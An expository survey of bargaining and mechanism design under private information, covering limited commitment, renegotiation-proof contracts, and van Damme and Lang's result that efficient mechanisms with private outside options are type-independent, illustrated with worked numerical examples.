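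The seller opens at 35.20 dollars, and a weak buyer accepts with probability 3/4. If she always accepted, a refusal would prove that the buyer was strong and the next price would be 20, so a weak buyer would do better to wait. Because she accepts only 3/4 of the time, a refusal leaves a one-in-five chance that the buyer is weak, which is just enough for the seller to ask for 28 next. His expected profit is 24.45 dollars, less than half of what he could get with commitment.

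The seller earns less when he makes offers more often. If a dollar loses only 1% of its value between offers, he opens at $22.38 and reaches $20 by the fourth offer, with an expected profit of $20.48. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, his expected profit falls to $20 and the sale takes place almost at once.

Commitment is thus worth about 30 dollars to this seller, but he would use it to exclude strong buyers. A fixed price of 100 dollars produces total gains of 50 dollars, while rapid bargaining without commitment produces almost 60, most of which go to weak buyers. A and B lose from renegotiation because they choose their rule together, whereas this seller would choose his rule alone, and the buyer is better off if the seller can't keep to it.

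The result depends on several assumptions, including that the buyer's lowest value exceeds the seller's cost. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 that without this gap, there are other equilibria in which the seller keeps much of his monopoly profit. The result also depends on patience, since Dilmé finds that a sufficiently patient seller captures nearly all the gains from trade.

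A deadline can also replace commitment. Suppose the talks must end at a date when a dollar will be worth 90 cents of today's money. Dilmé's formulas imply that, even with very frequent offers, the seller can then hold the price at 100 dollars throughout and expect about 48.67. A weak buyer gains nothing by waiting, because the price never falls. In this example, the same strategy works for any deadline at which a dollar is still worth more than about 15 cents. But the parties must be unable to extend the deadline, or the seller would have a reason to cut the price after the last refusal.

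### Contracts that keep the seller partly ignorant

A seller who offers several qualities at different prices learns about the buyer from her choice. In *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, Gretschko and Wambach ask which contracts he would leave unchanged after seeing that choice. Like Vartiainen, and unlike Neeman and Pavlov, they let an alternative replace a contract only if the alternative would itself survive renegotiation.

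In their example, a good of quality q costs q²/2 to produce and is worth θq to the buyer, whose type θ is uniform between 1 and 2, so the efficient quality is θ. With commitment, the seller offers quality 2(θ − 1) to type θ and earns an expected profit of 2/3. Every type except the highest gets less than the efficient quality, which makes it less attractive for higher types to imitate lower ones. But each buyer's choice reveals her type, so a seller without commitment would immediately offer her the efficient quality for a higher price.

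Without commitment, the seller's best contracts group buyer types into pools. Types between 1 and about 1.63 buy quality 1 at a price of 1, those between 1.63 and 1.87 buy quality 1.63 at a price of 2.03, and higher types fall into further, increasingly narrow pools. Within each pool, only the lowest type gets her efficient quality.

The parties don't renegotiate these contracts, even though most buyers would like better quality and would pay more than it costs to produce. The seller doesn't know which type in the pool he faces, so to give each type her efficient quality, he would have to offer a menu and leave the higher types enough information rent to choose honestly. Those rents would use up all the additional gains. He couldn't charge the lowest type more either, because she already has her efficient quality. He would make exactly the same profit as before, so he has no reason to reopen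 the contract.

Without commitment, the seller's expected profit is 0.577, about 13% less than with it. The buyer's average surplus rises from 0.33 to about 0.55, so here too the loss of commitment hurts only the side that writes the contract. Gretschko and Wambach warn that the result depends on a continuous range of types. With finitely many types and private values, the seller always gains by replacing a pooling contract with efficient ones, so renegotiation leaves only efficient contracts.

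Pooling is one way to limit what the seller learns. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, give a general method for choosing how much he should learn. The usual revelation principle fails without commitment, because a seller who hears the buyer's type will use it against her later. In their version of the principle, the buyer reports her type to the mechanism in confidence. The mechanism then produces an outcome for the current period and a public signal. They show that this signal can always be the belief the seller should now hold about her type.

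We can recast the opening price of 35.20 dollars in the sale as a mechanism. The buyer reports her type in confidence, and the mechanism sells to a weak buyer with probability 3/4 and never to a strong one. After a sale, the seller is certain that the buyer is weak. After no sale, he believes she is weak with probability 1/5. Weighted by the probabilities of sale and no sale, these beliefs must average to his initial belief, and they do, since 3/8 · 1 + 5/8 · 1/5 = 1/2.

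The designer can therefore search for the best mechanism subject to the usual honesty and participation constraints and the requirement that beliefs average out to the prior. Because the seller cannot commit, whatever he does next must also be optimal for him given the belief he then holds. Applying this method to a sale over two periods, Doval and Skreta find that a seller can sometimes do better by rationing the good than by posting prices. Earlier work favoured posted prices, but it considered only mechanisms in which the seller sees the buyer's message.

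Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, show that the seller's problem is formally related to that of a person whose plans are inconsistent over time. The seller must choose a mechanism today knowing that he will choose the next one to suit his interests at that time.

### Binding oneself not to renegotiate

The most direct remedy is to give the parties a way to commit. Ordinary contract law offers little help, because a court enforces a contract only when one party complains, and neither complains about a change that both want. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*, suggest that the parties could instead use smart contracts, scripts that carry out an agreement automatically and that nobody can alter when they are on a blockchain.

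Such a script can protect a contract only if it also controls what the parties might trade outside that contract. In Myerson's sale, a script could record "no sale" and accept no further instructions, but the seller could still sell the object under a new contract unless the script locked up or destroyed it. Partial control may still help. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes 2023) studies a seller who can write contracts covering many periods but decides in each period whether to keep the old one or replace it. It finds that his profit stays above the buyer's low value by a margin that doesn't vanish however patient the parties are, so the Coase conjecture fails.

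### Agreeing before types are known

It also matters when the parties agree on a mechanism. Crawford's 1985 paper starts from the argument, in the spirit of the Coase theorem, that parties who settle on a mechanism before learning their types can reach an incentive efficient outcome. Neither has anything to hide at that point, so they can choose the mechanism openly. If they already know their types, proposing or refusing a mechanism can reveal information, as the failed vote did in the example of the two partners.

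Crawford characterises the additional limits this leakage can impose and compares them with Holmstrom and Myerson's durability. He also finds at least one set of rules for choosing a mechanism under which parties who already know their types can reach the same incentive efficient outcomes as parties who commit earlier. Whether late agreement reduces efficiency therefore depends on how the parties bargain over the mechanism.

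Early agreement has a second advantage. A party who doesn't yet know its type will accept a mechanism that is good on average, even if one of its possible types would lose. The *expected-externality mechanism* of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, uses this freedom to reach full ex-post efficiency. It always takes the decision with the highest total value and, with two players, makes the following payment to player i:

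tᵢ = E[the other's value from the decision, given i's report] − E[i's value from the decision, given the other's report].

The first term is the payment in a Groves in expectations allocation, which makes honesty a best reply, and the player can't influence the second term. The payments always add up to zero because one player pays each term that the other receives.

In Myerson's sale, a seller who reports 0 always sells, and the object is worth 60 dollars to the buyer on average. If he reports 80, he sells only to a weak buyer, which gives her an average value of 50. The buyer therefore pays him 60 or 50 dollars, depending on his report. If she reports 100, she always gets the object, at an average cost to the seller of 40 dollars. If she reports 20, she gets it only from a seller who values it at nothing. She therefore pays another 40 dollars or nothing, depending on her own report. If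 the seller also returns a fixed 37.50 dollars to even out their shares, the result is this:

| | Buyer reports 20 (strong) | Buyer reports 100 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports 80 (strong) | No sale, but the buyer pays 12.50 | Sale at 52.50 |
| Seller reports 0 (weak) | Sale at 22.50 | Sale at 62.50 |

A weak trader expects $42.50 from reporting their type honestly and $32.50 from claiming to be strong. Every worthwhile sale takes place. Before learning their types, the traders expect $17.50 each, compared with $16.67 under the best mechanism that lets them stay out.

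But a strong trader again expects to lose 7.50 dollars and would rather walk away. A different fixed payment would only move the loss from one trader to the other.

The mechanism therefore requires the parties to commit to taking part, but not to commit against renegotiating. When both report honestly, it realises all the gains from trade, so the second premise of the renegotiation argument, that both parties can see a better outcome, never holds. It can also pass Neeman and Pavlov's test, because its Groves payments balance. A commitment to take part is easier to enforce than one not to renegotiate, because when a strong trader tries to leave, the other usually has a reason to object.

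D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove the result for independent types and extend it to some correlated ones. In *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet later found a more general condition on beliefs under which balanced payments can induce honest reporting.

### A default that makes refusal less attractive

Strong traders walk away from the expected-externality mechanism because they lose nothing by not trading. Schmitz (2002), in *On simple contracts, renegotiation under asymmetric information, and the hold-up problem*, suggests replacing the no-trade alternative with a simple contract that fixes a default level of trade. The parties sign it before learning their types. Once they know their types, they can replace the contract if both agree.

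For Myerson's traders, the default could be a coin toss that decides whether the object changes hands at 50 dollars. A weak trader would gain 50 dollars from the sale, and so expects to gain 25 from the toss. A strong trader would lose 30, and so expects to lose 15. Under the expected-externality mechanism, a weak trader expects to gain 42.50 dollars and a strong one to lose 7.50, so both traders prefer the mechanism to the coin toss, whatever their types. They can therefore adopt it after learning their types and still complete every worthwhile sale.

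The default also reduces the incentive to exaggerate, much as shared ownership does, because a seller who claims a high value now admits that the coin toss would hurt him.

Schmitz proves that a suitable default exists for every sale of the Myerson–Satterthwaite kind. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a default probability of 1/2 works, and an efficient mechanism can give every type at least 1/24 more than the default would. The figure is the same for two partners with equal shares, because a half chance of owning the object plays the same role as owning half of it.

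The same approach can encourage investment. If each party can invest in advance to raise its own value or lower its own cost, an efficient mechanism gives it the full additional gain from doing so. Schmitz shows that a simple default followed by renegotiation can then lead both parties to invest efficiently, even though neither observes the other's investment or type.

Under his remedy, there is no longer a better outcome that both parties can see, because the mechanism that replaces the default is efficient. But the remedy relies on commitment elsewhere, since a trader who refuses the new mechanism must expect the coin toss to go ahead even though it is wasteful. If the traders would keep talking after a refusal, strong traders might refuse in the hope of a better offer. Schmitz acknowledges this and replies that models of renegotiation commonly rely on such threats, because rejecting a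 take-it-or-leave-it offer usually leads to an inefficient outcome. He also assumes that a mediator who wants efficiency proposes the new mechanism, and notes that real parties often have no such mediator.

Schmitz mentions a real example of a random default, a coalition contract between two German political parties that provided for randomisation if they disagreed. If the good is divisible, the parties can instead agree to trade an intermediate quantity.

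### Contracts on facts that later come to light

Private information sometimes becomes public by the time the parties carry out their agreement. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study contracts whose terms depend on such information. A party can't gain by lying about a fact that everyone can check later, so these contracts need no incentive constraints.

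In their example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier must divide the profit from a joint product. The supplier privately knows whether it will have an old or a new chip ready, and the manufacturer privately knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other's two types are equally likely. The profit is 12 million dollars with old components, whichever chip they use. With new components, it is 15 million with a new chip and 9 million with an old one.

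One natural contract gives the supplier a third of the profit in every case. It is ex-post efficient because the parties divide all the money, so neither can gain except at the other's expense. But the supplier is risk-averse, and its share depends on components it knows nothing about. With an old chip it gets 4 or 3 million dollars, and with a new one 4 or 5 million.

A contract could instead pay the supplier 3.5 million dollars for an old chip and 4.5 million for a new one, regardless of the manufacturer's components. The supplier would get the same average payment without the risk. The manufacturer, which is indifferent to risk, would still expect 8 million whichever components it has. Both types of supplier would be better off and no type of manufacturer would be worse off, so the first contract was not interim efficient. Like the matching-reports mechanism, the first contract is ex-post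 efficient but leaves gains unrealized at an earlier stage.

The improved contract works only because the parties can eventually verify which chip the supplier delivers. If the contract relied on the supplier's word instead, a supplier with an old chip would claim to have a new one and collect an extra million dollars.

Verification lets the contract prescribe an efficient division in every case without having to reward honesty, so the parties won't see another outcome that is better for both. Even if they expect to renegotiate, they can't prepare for it by misreporting, because the terms depend on the facts rather than on their reports.

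This remedy works better for information about components or output than for information about what a party would have done without a deal. Once two firms sign an agreement, neither takes its outside option, and the value of that option may never become known. Outside options are the private information in van Damme and Lang's model, so the players still have to rely on reports or choose an agreement that doesn't depend on them.

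## What ex-post efficiency costs when outside options are private

When neither player can check the other's outside option, an agreement can depend on the outside options only through what the players report. Van Damme and Lang ask how much the agreement can depend on them if the players require ex-post efficiency, which in their model is equivalent to ex-post durability. Efficient mechanisms are easy to find in this model, unlike in the sale, but under fairly general conditions they are all *type-independent*, meaning that they give a player the same interim expected utility whatever its outside option.

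### A model in which only disagreement is uncertain

Two players choose from a list of agreements a₁, …, aₙ. Agreement a₁ is player 1's favourite and player 2's least favourite, and a₂ is the reverse. Each player values its own favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. Only player i knows the value tᵢ of its outside option. Every tᵢ is above 0, so each player would rather walk away than accept the other's favourite.

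Van Damme and Lang also assume that some lottery between a₁ and a₂ is better than disagreement for every type of both players. Suppose again that the outside option is worth 0.4 to a strong player and 0.2 to a weak one, and that a₁ and a₂ are the only agreements. Every type will then accept any fixed lottery that gives player 1 a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of their preferred agreement, and such a lottery is incentive compatible and ex-post efficient.

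It matters for efficiency that one lottery suits everybody. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel (2009) study bargaining over a pie of known size when each party can veto any outcome and nobody subsidises the parties. They find that some inefficiency is inevitable if private information is dispersed, however the outside options are correlated. Their result must concern cases in which no fixed split is acceptable to every type, because such a split would survive any veto.

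It also matters that a player's type affects only its own payoff. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay study countries that go to war if they fail to agree. They find that uncertainty about the other side's cost of war may be relatively benign, but that uncertainty about its strength makes a peaceful settlement much harder to guarantee. A country's private cost of war resembles the outside options in van Damme and Lang's model, but its private strength does not, because strength also affects the other country's expected payoff from fighting.

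If outside options were public, the standard theories of bargaining would all take them into account. Nash's solution, for example, maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement. When the only outcomes are a₁ and a₂, it selects player 1's favourite with probability ½ + (t₁ − t₂)/2. Two equally strong players therefore each get their favourite with probability ½, and a strong player facing a weak one gets theirs with probability 0.6.

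Suppose the types are private, independent and equally likely, and a mediator applies Nash's formula to the players' reports. A weak player who reports honestly expects ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.45. The same player would expect ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.55 by claiming to be strong.

### Independent types

No other efficient rule can reward strong players either, as a short proof shows. Fix a mechanism and suppose that the other player is honest. Each report r that player i might make leads to disagreement with some probability p₀(r) and to each agreement aₖ with some probability pₖ(r). When types are independent, these probabilities are the same for every type of player i, because every type has the same beliefs about the other player. A player of type tᵢ who reports r therefore expects

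Uᵢ(μ, r | tᵢ) = Σ pₖ(r) · uᵢ(aₖ) + p₀(r) · tᵢ, summed over the agreements k = 1, …, n.

The true type appears only in the last term. An efficient mechanism never selects disagreement, so p₀(r) is zero and that term disappears. All types of player i then get the same utility from any given report. If one report gave higher expected utility than another, every type would make it, even if it was false. Honest reporting is therefore optimal only if every type gets the same expected utility.

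This proof works for any shape of frontier and any number of players. It doesn't apply to Myerson's sale, where disagreement is sometimes efficient and p₀ can differ between types.

The same formula shows what it costs to treat types differently. Take two types of one player, t and t′, with t the stronger. If the weaker type copies the stronger one, it gets the same outcomes, but disagreement is worth t − t′ less to it. If the stronger type copies the weaker one, disagreement is worth t − t′ more to it. Neither wants to lie only if

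p₀(t′) · (t − t′) ≤ Uᵢ(μ | t) − Uᵢ(μ | t′) ≤ p₀(t) · (t − t′).

Under Nash's formula, a strong player would expect 0.1 more than a weak one if everybody were honest. Since t − t′ is 0.2, a mechanism can preserve this difference only if strong players fail to agree at least half of the time. One such mechanism leaves two strong players without a deal, tosses a coin between two weak ones, and gives a strong player a 0.65 chance of winning against a weak one. A strong player then expects 0.525 and a weak one 0.425. Compared with a coin toss in every case, the strong player gains 0.025 and the weak player loses 0.075.

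An almost efficient mechanism must therefore be almost type-independent. If the probability of disagreement never exceeds 5%, a strong player can expect at most 0.01 more than a weak one. Van Damme and Lang also use the left-hand inequality to prove a partial converse. If a mechanism is type-independent, p₀ must be zero for every type except the strongest, so the players can disagree only when both have their best possible outside option.

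### Why correlation seems to offer a way out

When types are correlated, a player's type affects its beliefs as well as its payoff from disagreement, so different types may prefer different reports even if disagreement never occurs. Negative correlation, as when two firms compete for the same partner, looks especially promising because a weak player then has some reason to believe an opponent who claims to be strong.

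Suppose that each player is strong or weak with equal probability, and believes with probability 0.8 that the other is the opposite type. A mediator wants to give a strong player 0.6 against a weak one and to toss a coin between two weak players. An honest weak player expects 0.8 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.42. The mediator must also decide what happens when both players claim to be strong, which is the most likely result if a weak player lies.

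Let x be player 1's payoff in that case. A weak player 1 who lies expects 0.8x + 0.2 · 0.6, so honesty requires x to be at most 0.375. The same calculation for player 2 requires 1 − x to be at most 0.375. The mediator would need to give each player at most 0.375, which is impossible in an efficient outcome because their payoffs sum to 1.

Disagreement can punish both players when both claim to be strong. A weak player who lies then expects only 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.28. Honest strong players expect 0.56 and honest weak ones 0.42, so the mechanism responds to types as intended. But the players also end in disagreement when both really are strong, which happens one time in ten.

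### The theorem for correlated types

Van Damme and Lang prove that choosing different payoffs cannot avoid this problem. If the Pareto frontier is linear and the prior has full support, every ex-post efficient mechanism is type-independent, regardless of how the types are correlated.

Their proof treats the mechanism as a game in which the players' strategies are their possible reports. Normally the payoffs from a pair of reports depend on the players' true types. But an efficient mechanism selects only agreements, which are worth the same to every type, so a single payoff table applies to all types. Full support ensures that this holds for every pair of reports, because any pair could be truthful.

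The next step uses *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* gives a common interpretation, in which a mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known probability distribution and privately recommends one to each player. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring the recommendation while the other follows it. In the reporting game, a player's type works like a recommendation to report that type. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible exactly when the prior f is a correlated equilibrium of the game.

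Because the frontier is linear, the two payoffs in each cell of the table add up to 1. This makes the game *constant-sum*, so it has a value v. By randomising in the right way, player 1 can secure an expected payoff of at least v whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can secure at least 1 − v.

For every type of player 1, honest reporting is a best reply given its beliefs about player 2, so it does at least as well as the randomisation that secures v. Every type of player 1 therefore expects at least v and, by the same argument, every type of player 2 expects at least 1 − v. Because the two players' payoffs, averaged over all types, add up to 1, no type can expect more than its minimum, so every type of player 1 expects exactly v and every type of player 2 expects exactly 1 − v.

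This result relies on a property of constant-sum games from Forges's (1990) one-page note, *Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*. Viossat builds on the note to show that, in such a game, every strategy used in some correlated equilibrium is a best reply to the beliefs of any player who follows a recommendation. Each type in an efficient mechanism must therefore be indifferent between all possible reports, so honesty is a best reply but never the only one.

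This indifference makes correlation even less useful. Each report by player 1 must yield an expected payoff of v under the beliefs of each of player 1's types. If these types hold as many linearly independent beliefs as player 2 has types, each report must yield v against each type of player 2 separately. The mechanism must then give the players the same expected payoffs at every pair of reports. When each player has two types, any correlation has this effect. When types are independent, all types of a player have the same beliefs, so there are more possible mechanisms. The outcome can then vary with the reports, as it does in the matching-reports mechanism, as long as each type expects the same payoff on average.

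### Impossible pairs of types

The theorem fails if some pairs of types cannot occur, because the mechanism can then use disagreement to deter lying without disagreement ever occurring between honest players. Suppose that the players are never both strong, and that the other three combinations each have probability one third. The mechanism gives a strong player 0.6 against a weak one, tosses a coin between two weak players, and selects disagreement if both claim to be strong. A weak player expects 0.45 from being honest and 0.40 from lying. A strong player knows that the other is weak and expects 0.6 from being honest and 0.5 from lying. Both players are therefore honest, and disagreement never happens.

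Perfect correlation, positive or negative, allows similar threats without any loss of efficiency, but only if there is no doubt at all. Van Damme and Lang consider outside options that are perfectly negatively correlated, which each player observes with a small chance of error. Every pair of observations is then possible, and every efficient mechanism must be type-independent, however small the chance of error. If the players observe without error, many efficient mechanisms respond to the types.

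This sudden change comes partly from the strict definition of efficiency. If two strong players meet with probability 1%, the threat of disagreement wastes gains of 0.2 with only that probability, and players who could commit would probably accept this loss.

Renegotiation makes the problem more serious, even if two strong players can never meet. If both players claim to be strong, at least one has lied, but both still prefer a coin toss to disagreement. A weak player who expects the coin toss gets ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.55 from claiming to be strong and 0.45 from honesty, so the threat of disagreement no longer deters lying. The exception for impossible pairs of reports therefore depends on a threat that the players would not carry out. Van Damme and Lang show that when the frontier is linear, a mechanism that must be efficient after every pair of reports, including impossible ones, is type-independent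 for any prior.

### A third player

With three players, a mechanism can punish one and give what that player loses to the other two. Van Damme and Lang construct an example in which each player has a favourite outcome, worth 1 to that player and nothing to the others. Outside options are worth 0 to a weak player and some amount below 1/3 to a strong one. If all three report the same type, the mechanism selects each favourite with equal probability. Otherwise, it selects with equal probability between the favourites of the two players who report the same type, and the third player gets nothing.

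Suppose that all three players are weak with probability 0.3, exactly one is strong with probability 0.15, exactly two are strong with probability 0.3, and all three are strong with probability 0.25. A weak player expects 0.30 from honesty and 0.17 from lying, and a strong player expects 0.37 from honesty and 0.23 from lying. The mechanism is efficient, and it favours strong players because they are less likely to be the only one of their type. It can do both only if types are correlated, since the proof for independent types applies to any number of players.

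### A frontier that bends

If the frontier is not linear, the theorem still holds when types are independent, as the simple proof shows. It also holds if at least one player, say player 1, has only two types. Player 2's types choose reports that do well against the type of player 1 they expect, and on the frontier whatever is better for player 2 is worse for player 1. So each type of player 1 tends to face the reports against which its own honest report does badly. Honesty can then be a best reply for both types of player 1 only if they learn nothing from player 2's reports, which means types are independent.

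With three types each, a mechanism can be efficient and still respond to types. Van Damme and Lang return to the compromise worth 0.7 to each player. Each player is weak (w) or has one of two strong types, s₁ and s₂, and every outside option is worth at most 0.5. With ε small, the prior is this:

| | s₁ | s₂ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | ε | ε | ¼ − 2ε |
| s₂ | ε | ε | ¼ − 2ε |
| w | ¼ − 2ε | ¼ − 2ε | 4ε |

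A strong player thus nearly always faces a weak one, and vice versa. The mechanism selects the compromise if both players report being weak. If only one does, it selects the strong player's favourite with probability 1/6 and the compromise with probability 5/6. If both report being strong, it selects player 2's favourite when their exact types match and player 1's when they differ. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

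| | Player 2 reports s₁ | Player 2 reports s₂ | Player 2 reports w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 reports s₁ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3/4, 7/12 |
| Player 1 reports s₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3/4, 7/12 |
| Player 1 reports w | 7/12, 3/4 | 7/12, 3/4 | 7/10, 7/10 |

As ε approaches zero, a strong player's expected payoff approaches 3/4 and a weak player's approaches 7/12. With ε = 0.01, a strong player expects 0.73 by being honest and 0.69 by claiming to be weak. A weak player expects 0.59 by being honest and 0.52 by claiming to be strong.

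The mechanism uses the four cells at the top left to punish a weak player who lies. The liar will probably face a strong player and cannot predict whether their exact types will match. The result, as in the matching-reports mechanism, is an even gamble between the two favourites. This gamble hurts both players, as disagreement would, but each possible outcome is efficient. On a linear frontier, such a gamble would waste nothing, so it could not punish both players.

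This exception is also vulnerable to renegotiation. If the players learned that both had claimed to be strong but did not yet know whether their exact types matched, both would prefer the compromise. A weak player who expected this would get 0.70 by claiming to be strong, and the mechanism would unravel.

The types s₁ and s₂ can have the same outside option and beliefs, and differ only in name. Merging them would leave each player with two types and make every efficient mechanism type-independent. Yet John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten assumed in their 1972 theory of bargaining that splitting a type into identical copies should not change the solution. Van Damme and Lang take the example as a sign that this assumption is less harmless than it seems.

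Money can straighten a bent frontier. If the players value money equally and have unlimited amounts, they can choose the agreement with the highest total value and divide the gains through payments. The published version of the theorem covers the case with money for mechanisms that are also individually rational, provided that the players' budgets satisfy what van Damme and Lang call "a certain condition". Suppose that player 1's favourite agreement has the highest total value. An efficient mechanism can then select another agreement only if player 1 has handed over all its money. If player 1's budget is large enough compared with player 2's, no type of player 1 would accept even a small risk of that outcome.

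The budget may have to be very large. Suppose that the favourite is worth 1 to player 1, player 1's worst outside option is worth 0.2, and player 2 has a budget of 1. If player 1 may assign some types of player 2 a probability as low as one in ten, the condition in the 2022 version of the paper requires player 1 to have a budget of more than 18.

### Outside options as bargaining power

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advise negotiators to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. "The better your BATNA, the greater your power", they write. This holds in Nash's solution when outside options are public. If player 1's outside option improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and player 2's stays at 0.2, player 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

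If only player 1 knows that its outside option has improved, an efficient mechanism gives it nothing extra under the theorem's conditions. Claiming the improvement doesn't help, because a player without a better alternative could make the same claim. Van Damme and Lang conclude that negotiators should also make sure the other side knows about the improvement, and perhaps make it common knowledge. A verifiable written offer from another partner may therefore help a negotiator more than a slightly better offer that must stay secret.

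A private outside option still has value if the talks break down. General beliefs about outside options can also affect the deal, because the theorem takes the prior as fixed. A player from a group known to have good alternatives may get better terms than one from a group known to have poor ones, but all players within a group get the same terms.

An efficient mechanism must give every type of a player at least what its strongest possible type needs. A strong player 2 needs at least 0.4, so a weak player 2 must also get at least 0.4, which is twice what disagreement is worth to it. Even if player 1 could dictate the mechanism, it could not hold every type of player 2 to its outside option without losing efficiency. It might prefer to lose efficiency, as it does with the 0.8 to 0.2 offer, which a strong player 2 refuses. Sergei Severinov showed in 2008 that with three or more players and correlated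 types, a player who dictates the mechanism can generally take the whole surplus.

### Equal players and equal gains

Suppose two players are in the same position before they learn their types, and ask a mediator for a solution that treats them alike. If the frontier is linear and the prior has full support, an efficient mechanism must give every type of player 1 the same expected payoff v and every type of player 2 the expected payoff 1 − v. Equal treatment requires v to be ½. Any symmetric and efficient mechanism therefore gives every type the same expected payoff as a coin toss between the two players' favourite outcomes.

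In the dispute over an indivisible dollar, the mediator must therefore offer each player an even chance, however risk-averse they are. If the players' types were public, Nash's solution would give a more risk-averse player a better chance, because that player values the sure payment from disagreement more. To treat the players equally, the mediator must ignore this difference between their types.

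Equal chances are not the same as equal gains. A coin toss leaves a strong player 0.1 better off than disagreement and a weak one 0.3 better off. A mediator might prefer both players to gain the same amount whatever their types, so that

U₁(μ | t₁) − t₁ = U₂(μ | t₂) − t₂ for every t₁ and t₂.

Comparing the players' gains makes sense if their utilities can be measured on a common scale, such as money. When outside options are public, the players can gain equally by each receiving their outside option plus half of the surplus. Equal gains conflict with efficiency when outside options are private, because they require a player's utility to rise one for one with its outside option, while under a type-independent mechanism it doesn't rise at all.

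For independent types, van Damme and Lang prove that the only mechanism with equal gains is one in which the players never agree. If every type gains g, a strong player expects 0.4 + g and a weak one 0.2 + g. A weak player who claims to be strong gets 0.4 + g, minus 0.2 whenever the players disagree. Lying is therefore no better than honesty only if a strong player never reaches agreement. But then a strong player gains nothing, so g is zero. Any agreement between the two favourites would produce a positive total gain, so the players can never reach one.

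Correlation between the players' types can make equal gains possible, but it does not make them efficient. In the earlier example, each player thinks the other is the opposite type with probability 0.8, and they disagree if both claim to be strong. If a strong player gets 0.6375 instead of 0.6 against a weak one, strong players expect 0.59 and weak players expect 0.39. Both types then gain 0.19 and have no reason to lie, but the mechanism still ends in disagreement one time in ten.

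## The ex-ante utilitarian solution and fairness between types

When outside options are private, a mediator cannot achieve both equal gains and efficiency. The mediator could instead add up the players' expected utilities and choose the mechanism with the highest total. This is the *ex-ante utilitarian solution*, which Myerson and Satterthwaite used to find the best rule for the sale with uniform values.

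### Maximising the sum

The solution is the incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism μ that maximises

Σ f(t₁, t₂) · [u₁(μ(t₁, t₂), t₁) + u₂(μ(t₁, t₂), t₂)], summed over all pairs of types.

Grouping the terms by type turns this into

Σ f₁(t₁) · U₁(μ | t₁) + Σ f₂(t₂) · U₂(μ | t₂), with each sum over one player's types.

Each type's expected utility therefore counts in proportion to the type's probability. If one type of seller has a probability of 1% and the other 99%, a rule that costs the rare type 50 dollars and brings the common type 51 cents raises the sum.

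In Myerson's sale, the ex-ante utilitarian solution is the mechanism with y = 20 and q = 5/6, where y is a weak trader's profit from a sale with a strong trader and q is the probability of such a sale. Each trader's expected profit before learning their type is 16.67 dollars. No feasible mechanism gives the two traders a higher total expected profit. If one did, an even lottery between it and its mirror image, in which the seller and the buyer swap roles, would give each trader half of that higher total, and Myerson found that no feasible mechanism gives both traders more than 16.67 dollars.

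### Choosing without knowing who one will be

The usual defence of the solution is to imagine someone who will take part in the sale but doesn't yet know whether as seller or buyer, weak or strong, and who thinks the four positions equally likely. Under any mechanism, this person expects the average of the four positions' profits, which is half the utilitarian sum. Anyone who maximises expected utility would therefore choose the utilitarian solution.

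For this reason, John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a just society should maximise average utility. John Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a similar veil of ignorance, but concluded that they would protect whoever turned out worst off. In Myerson's sale, that would mean protecting the strong traders, who expect no gain under the utilitarian solution.

Real bargainers often know their types already, so the ignorant person is a fiction. Nehring (2004), in *The veil of public ignorance*, offers a defence that doesn't need one. His players have private information when they make their agreement. They have also accepted the sum of utilities as their standard for cases in which everybody knows everything, and they want to extend it to cases in which they don't. He imposes two axioms on how they rank plans:

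- *State independence.* If it is common knowledge that one plan gives at least as high a total as another whatever the facts turn out to be, it is at least as good.
- *Interim Pareto dominance.* If it is common knowledge that every player prefers one plan to another, given what that player knows, it is better. If every player is indifferent, the plans are equally good.

Provided that the players share a common prior, only one ranking satisfies both axioms, and it is the ranking by ex-ante expected total utility.

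The sale shows how the axioms lead to this result. Suppose the buyer is weak and there is one extra dollar to give to either a strong seller or a weak one.

1. By state independence, giving the dollar to the strong seller is as good as giving it to the weak buyer he faces, because the total is the same.
2. A weak buyer thinks that the seller is equally likely to be strong or weak. She is therefore indifferent between a dollar when he is strong and a dollar when he is weak, and by the Pareto axiom the two are equally good.
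3. By state independence again, a dollar for the buyer when the seller is weak is as good as a dollar for that weak seller.

A dollar for a strong seller therefore counts as much as a dollar for a weak one. If weak sellers were three times as common as strong ones, the buyer would want three dollars from meetings with strong sellers for each dollar given up in meetings with weak ones, and a weak seller's dollar would count three times as much. The buyer's beliefs about the seller thus determine the weights on the seller's types.

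Without a common prior, the axioms contradict each other. Suppose one player thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.6, the other thinks it will land tails with probability 0.6, and both know this. If they bet a dollar, each expects to gain 20 cents, so by the Pareto axiom the bet is better than not betting. But the bet only moves a dollar from one player to the other, and by state independence it is no better.

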